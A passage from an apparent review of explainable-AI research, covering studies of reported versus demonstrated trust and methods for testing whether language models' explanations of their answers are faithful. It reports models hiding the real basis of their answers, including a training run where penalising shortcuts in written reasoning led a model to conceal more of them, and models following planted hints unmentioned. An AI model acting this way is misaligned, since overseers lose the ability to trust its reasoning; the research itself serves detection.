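Papenmeier and colleagues found a similar problem with a question about predictability. Their classifiers with 97% and 3% accuracy were equally predictable, since one always gave the opposite answer to the other. Yet people who saw no highlights rated the accurate one 3.2 for predictability and the inaccurate one 2.1. They may have been rating how often they agreed with the classifier.

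### Do people act on the trust they report?

*The Dynamics of Trust in XAI* (Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes perceived trust, which people report, from demonstrated trust, which they show by handing a decision to the AI before seeing its answer. In the study, 360 participants classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous. They practised on five mushrooms with SHAP charts and feedback, then faced 20 new ones without charts or predictions. For each new mushroom, they could answer themselves or delegate to the model. They earned 15 points for a correct answer and lost points for a wrong one, 25 in the high-risk group and 10 in the low-risk group. The points affected their pay.

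Participants delegated only 35% of the decisions, although nearly 89% of them knew little or nothing about mushrooms. They were wrong on 44.8% of the mushrooms they classified themselves, while the model was wrong on about 20% of those they delegated. With these error rates, the average result per mushroom in the high-risk group would be

own decision: 0.552 × 15 − 0.448 × 25 = −2.9 points

delegated: 0.80 × 15 − 0.20 × 25 = +7.0 points

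In the low-risk group, the figures would be 3.8 and 10.0. People in both groups would have done better by delegating more, but neither the size of the penalty nor the chance to experiment with the charts during practice significantly changed how often they delegated.

By the end, most participants reported a tendency to trust the model. Trust ratings differed significantly between people who had delegated more and those who had delegated less, but delegation accounted for only about 1% of the variation, so a person's rating was almost no help in predicting how often they had used the model.

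Delegation is not a pure measure of trust either. Some participants may have classified the mushrooms themselves because they enjoyed it, wanted to learn, or overrated their own ability. The study also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether explanations widen or narrow the gap between what participants said and what they did.

Silva and colleagues similarly found that neither the type of explanation nor its rated explainability affected how often people accepted the robot's advice, whether it was right or wrong. They infer that trust was unrelated to accepting advice. This is plausible, but correlating the two would be a more direct test.

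### Should explanations raise trust?

Many researchers argue that rising trust is the wrong goal, because people should trust a model more only if it deserves it. The alternative is trust calibration, which *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) defines as aligning users' confidence in a system with its actual reliability. Buçinca and colleagues want explanations to produce the right amount of trust, and Atf and Lewis argue for making systems trustworthy, not just trusted. An explanation that persuades loan officers to trust a bank's unreliable model does harm, but it would look like a success in a study that measures only average trust.

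Explanations that hid a model's bias won far more trust than those that revealed it, and people making decisions about meals put more trust in the explanations with which they caught fewer errors. A researcher who wants to use trust ratings should at least collect them for both a reliable and an unreliable model, and check whether the explanation widens the gap between the two sets of ratings.

In Papenmeier and colleagues' data, trust in the 97% classifier exceeded trust in the 76% one by 0.4 points without highlights, 0.1 with faithful highlights and 0.5 with random ones. By this test, faithful highlights made calibration worse and random ones gave the best result. With about 32 people per group, these differences are uncertain, but they show how the test can mislead. Random highlights probably widened the gap by making the mediocre classifier look worse, without helping people decide which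 of its labels to accept.

A single trust rating at the end of a session can't show whether people trusted the right outputs. It also can't show whether they trusted the model enough, because nobody knows what trust score out of 5 a 97% accurate classifier should get. Researchers can avoid these problems by asking participants to estimate the model's accuracy and by counting over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

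Defenders of ratings reply that a tool can only help people if they use it. *Measuring Perceived Trust in XAI-Assisted Decision-Making by Eliciting a Mental Model* (2023) argues that perceived trust matters because it affects whether people accept, adopt and depend on a system, though it distinguishes stated trust from demonstrated trust. Buçinca and colleagues also concede that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI and follow its recommendations.

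So far the experiments give this reply little support. Reported trust was almost unrelated to delegation in the mushroom study, and Rong and colleagues describe research in which people said they trusted a model but did not follow its suggestions. Ratings from a proxy task seem especially unreliable for predicting adoption. When Buçinca and colleagues asked which AI people would rather use to evaluate food, 62% of those in the proxy task chose the one that showed similar meals, but most people who had actually made such decisions preferred the other.

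However, these experiments lasted minutes and used paid participants, so they tested whether people followed advice, not whether they would keep using a tool at work. Someone who dislikes a system may follow its advice in an experiment but switch it off at work. In a fair test, researchers would give loan officers several explanation tools, collect ratings after a day of real cases, and record which tools the officers still used a month later.

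If satisfaction predicts adoption, the Social Security result is more worrying. People were as satisfied with the agent whose explanations taught them nothing as with the one whose explanations helped, so they might adopt either just as readily.

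## What changes when a language model writes the explanation?

A user can ask a large language model (LLM) why it recommended approving a loan. The model might write, "I recommended approval because the applicant has a high income and no debts." This takes seconds to produce and anyone can read it, but it contains no importance scores, so a researcher can't delete the inputs in order of importance and plot a curve. The stated reasons may also justify the loan without having led to the recommendation, which could have been based on the applicant's postcode. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses "explanation" to mean the details that support an answer, whether or not they describe how the model arrived at it.

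An LLM can write its reasons before or after the answer. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, so it can't have influenced that answer. Reasoning text, or chain of thought, comes first and becomes part of the input the model uses to generate the answer. Reasoning text is therefore more likely to be faithful, but the model can still write steps it doesn't use, or use information it never writes down. Users also often don't see the original reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary.

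*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model's explanations of its answers are generally open to doubt, because the model generates them in the same way as the answers, without access to the process that produced those answers. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

Researchers have four main ways to test such texts:

| Test | Procedure | Sign of an unfaithful explanation |
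|---|---|---|
| Changed input | Change a fact in the question and ask again | The answer changes, but the explanation never mentioned that fact |
| Planted hint | Add a hint that points to one answer | The model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint |
| Altered reasoning | Edit or delete part of the text and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| Prediction | Ask a reader to predict the model's answers to related questions | The explanation doesn't improve the predictions |

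### Changing the input

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies this test to whole concepts, comparing those that most affect a model's answers with those its explanations mention.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a flawed explanation that the test can catch. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Swerving contradicts that principle, and the explanation had not mentioned gender.

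Researchers can also ask the model for a claim that is easier to check, such as a changed input meant to flip its answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests this with ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. The explanation counts as faithful if the changed input flips the model's answer. A model could pass by rewriting the whole text, so the study also measures how close the new input is to the original.

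The test mainly detects omissions, so an explanation that lists every fact in the loan application would pass. To find false statements, a researcher has to change the facts that the explanation names and check whether the model's answer ever changes.

Herrewijnen and colleagues consider such tests unreliable for LLMs. The same model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and removing a comma can change its answer. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence. Running each version many times gives stronger evidence. If approvals fell from 95 in 100 runs to 40, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but the new wording could still be the cause.

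Another objection is that a model may still predict the same sentiment for a review after all the words that express it are removed. This seems less of a problem. If the explanation credited those words, the unchanged prediction is a good reason to doubt the explanation, as those who raise the objection partly concede.

### Planting a hint

In a hint test, a researcher asks the model a question, then asks it again with a hint such as "a senior colleague thinks the answer is to reject". She then counts how many explanations mention the hint, using only the cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer.

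The evaluator knows that the hint helped cause the new answer, so she can tell that an explanation is incomplete if it leaves the hint out. An explanation that mentions the hint may still be wrong about everything else. Hints are also artificial, and a model that mentions a hint it followed may be less likely to mention a postcode that affected its answer.

Newer models also follow hints less often, which leaves fewer explanations to test. If an older model switches its answer on 300 of 1,000 questions and a newer one on 10, the newer model's result depends on ten explanations. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company says it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning.

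Training can also change what a model mentions. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement.

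### Altering the reasoning

If a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, changing the reasoning should sometimes change the answer. Researchers can test this by deleting a step or inserting a mistake, then letting the model continue from there. If the answer changes, the text had some influence, but an unchanged answer is ambiguous because the model may have ignored the text, corrected the mistake, or reached the answer another way.

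In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) use a related test for post-hoc explanations. They edit an explanation to support a different answer and give it to the model in a new session. If the model adopts the new answer, they count the original explanation as faithful. This is a weak test of fidelity, because a model that follows any explanation it is given would pass even if its original explanation were unfaithful.

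On about half of the explanations, this metric disagreed with one that averages three checks: whether the explanation contains the answers to questions generated from it, whether rewriting it changes the prediction, and whether the model detects that too little information remains after the keywords it chose are removed.

Part of that disagreement comes from the cut-off. The researchers counted only the top quarter of scores on the averaged metric as faithful. If the other metric counts half of all explanations as faithful, two unrelated metrics would disagree 50% of the time. If it counts three quarters as faithful, the two must disagree on at least half. The disagreement rate is a good reason not to trust either metric alone, but it can't show how different they are.

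The main purpose of the study was to find out which explanations help when they appear in a prompt as worked examples. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral-7B six solved examples before each new question. These are the average accuracies with randomly chosen examples:

| Benchmark | No explanations | Model's own | By GPT-4o-mini | By people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (ECQA) | 79.1% | 75.3% | 79.9% | 77.3% |
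| Logical relation of two sentences (e-SNLI) | 72.4% | 71.1% | 70.1% | 72.6% |
| Sarcasm (SNARKS) | 58.7% | 55.6% | 80.1% | – |
| True-or-false expressions | 67.1% | 87.7% | 90.0% | – |
| Causal judgement | 61.9% | 65.0% | 65.0% | – |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 72.4% | 69.0% | 76.8% | – |

The models' own explanations led to worse results than no explanations on four of the six benchmarks. Choosing the explanations with the highest fidelity scores raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point on average, whichever metric the researchers used. Choosing those with the lowest scores reduced accuracy by 3.5 points with the averaged metric and 4.1 points with the editing test.

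The 4.1-point loss is weak evidence for fidelity because it comes from a 38-point fall in mathematics. On the other five benchmarks, explanations that did worst on the editing test raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 1.1 points for those that did best. The examples were also questions that the model had got wrong, and the researchers had it write new explanations for the correct answers. Those explanations don't describe how the model reached its own answers, so the results provide little evidence about the value of faithful explanations.

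### Predicting answers to related questions

The prediction test is a form of counterfactual simulation. Mayne and colleagues used it on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the questions came from real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and the related question usually differed in at most two facts. Five other language models predicted the answers with and without the explanation. The score is

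normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it provides 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, a gain of 30%. The actual gains were between 11% and 37%, so the explanations helped for every model. But for between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. The gain also varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

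The researchers then replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on normalised gain, which the researchers take as evidence of self-knowledge. The substitutes still provided 88% to 95% of the original gain, so most of an explanation's predictive value seems to come from reasons that another capable model would also give. A good score on this test shows that the explanation is informative, but it is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

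Results are worse for open-ended prompts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes by Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B. The models' ordinary explanations did not improve predictions. After the models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change the behaviour.

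People gain little from such explanations too. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Participants saw the explanations in a second phase, so practice could account for some of either increase.

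### Can readers recognise a faithful explanation?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which parts of a reasoning text matter. They removed one sentence at a time from solutions to school mathematics problems by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, and recorded whether a later sentence changed. In each of 50 questions, 80 people were asked to choose the one influential sentence out of four. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time.

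This is good evidence that people misjudge how the sentences depend on each other, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model reached its answer. In the paper's example, the influential sentence is a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Removing it changed what the model wrote next, but the final answer might well have been the same.

Palod and colleagues asked people to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of which were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people. The last column gives the share of responses that called the explanation helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer:

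| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Post-hoc argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Post-hoc arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the post-hoc arguments, which were not a record of how R1 had worked. Yet people found the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how R1 worked, and R1's actual reasoning text least helpful.

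People accepted wrong answers equally often with and without reasoning text, so the figures don't support the researchers' other conclusion, that this text makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. People shown arguments on both sides did best on wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 of them, so a 7-point difference could easily be chance.

Deliberately false explanations can also go unnoticed. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), 99 people imagined being reporters who wanted help with headlines. The researchers had told the model to make up the explanations for some of its suggestions. Trust did not differ significantly between types of explanation when people rated each response separately (p = 0.60). People did place the false explanations lower when they ranked responses side by side, but ordinary users rarely get that comparison.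 The study didn't check whether the supposedly honest explanations were faithful.

### How do length and confidence affect trust?

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate how likely an LLM's answers were to be right. Explanations that began with "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. Longer explanations raised it, but the extra length did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

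The researchers measured the chance that a person rates a right answer higher than a wrong one, where guessing scores 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of how sure the model was. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information that the models' usual explanations didn't convey. When the team analysed only responses whose wording matched those probabilities, people's estimates improved, but their own answers to the questions did not.

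In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with an LLM's help. Explanations made them rely more on the LLM whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones, perhaps because people can check a source.

People also relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. This result needs more support, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. The researchers had not inserted these contradictions deliberately, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

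These studies test whether people trust the right answers, which is separate from fidelity. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating LLM explanations as arguments for a person to assess. A loan officer can check whether an applicant has a high income, but that won't show whether the model used the applicant's income.

### Can another language model judge the explanation?

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often ask a second LLM to grade explanations. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) used such a judge to compare methods for explaining LLM errors. It turned each method's output into a short text and gave this to the judge along with the question, the model's answer and the correct answer. The judge then scored the text's "faithfulness" from 0 to 10.

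The judge ran no tests on the model. If a question mentions a bank beside a river, a judge can identify "river" as the word that *should* settle the meaning of "bank", but those four items don't show whether the model used it. The paper's own method averaged 0.71 on a rescaled score, compared with 0.23 for attention maps. This suggests its explanations were more convincing to the judge, but evidence of their fidelity would require experiments on the model.

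Researchers usually defend an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people. In Hong and Roth's study, an LLM predicting GPT-4's answers matched human predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Explanations also appeared much more helpful when LLMs were the judges, improving their accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points for people, although the human study covered only a subset of the material.

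A judge whose ratings agree with people's can replace human raters as a cheaper way to measure plausibility, but even perfect agreement would not make its ratings a measure of fidelity. When people rated how well texts explained R1's answers, they gave the highest marks to text from a different model, and a judge that copied their ratings exactly would do the same.

An LLM judge is more useful for reading the results of an experiment. Levy and colleagues used one to decide whether removing a sentence had changed the meaning of a later one, and it was right in all 200 cases they checked by hand. A judge could similarly check thousands of explanations for mentions of a planted hint. The evidence about fidelity then comes from what the researchers did to the model, and people can verify a sample of the judge's readings.
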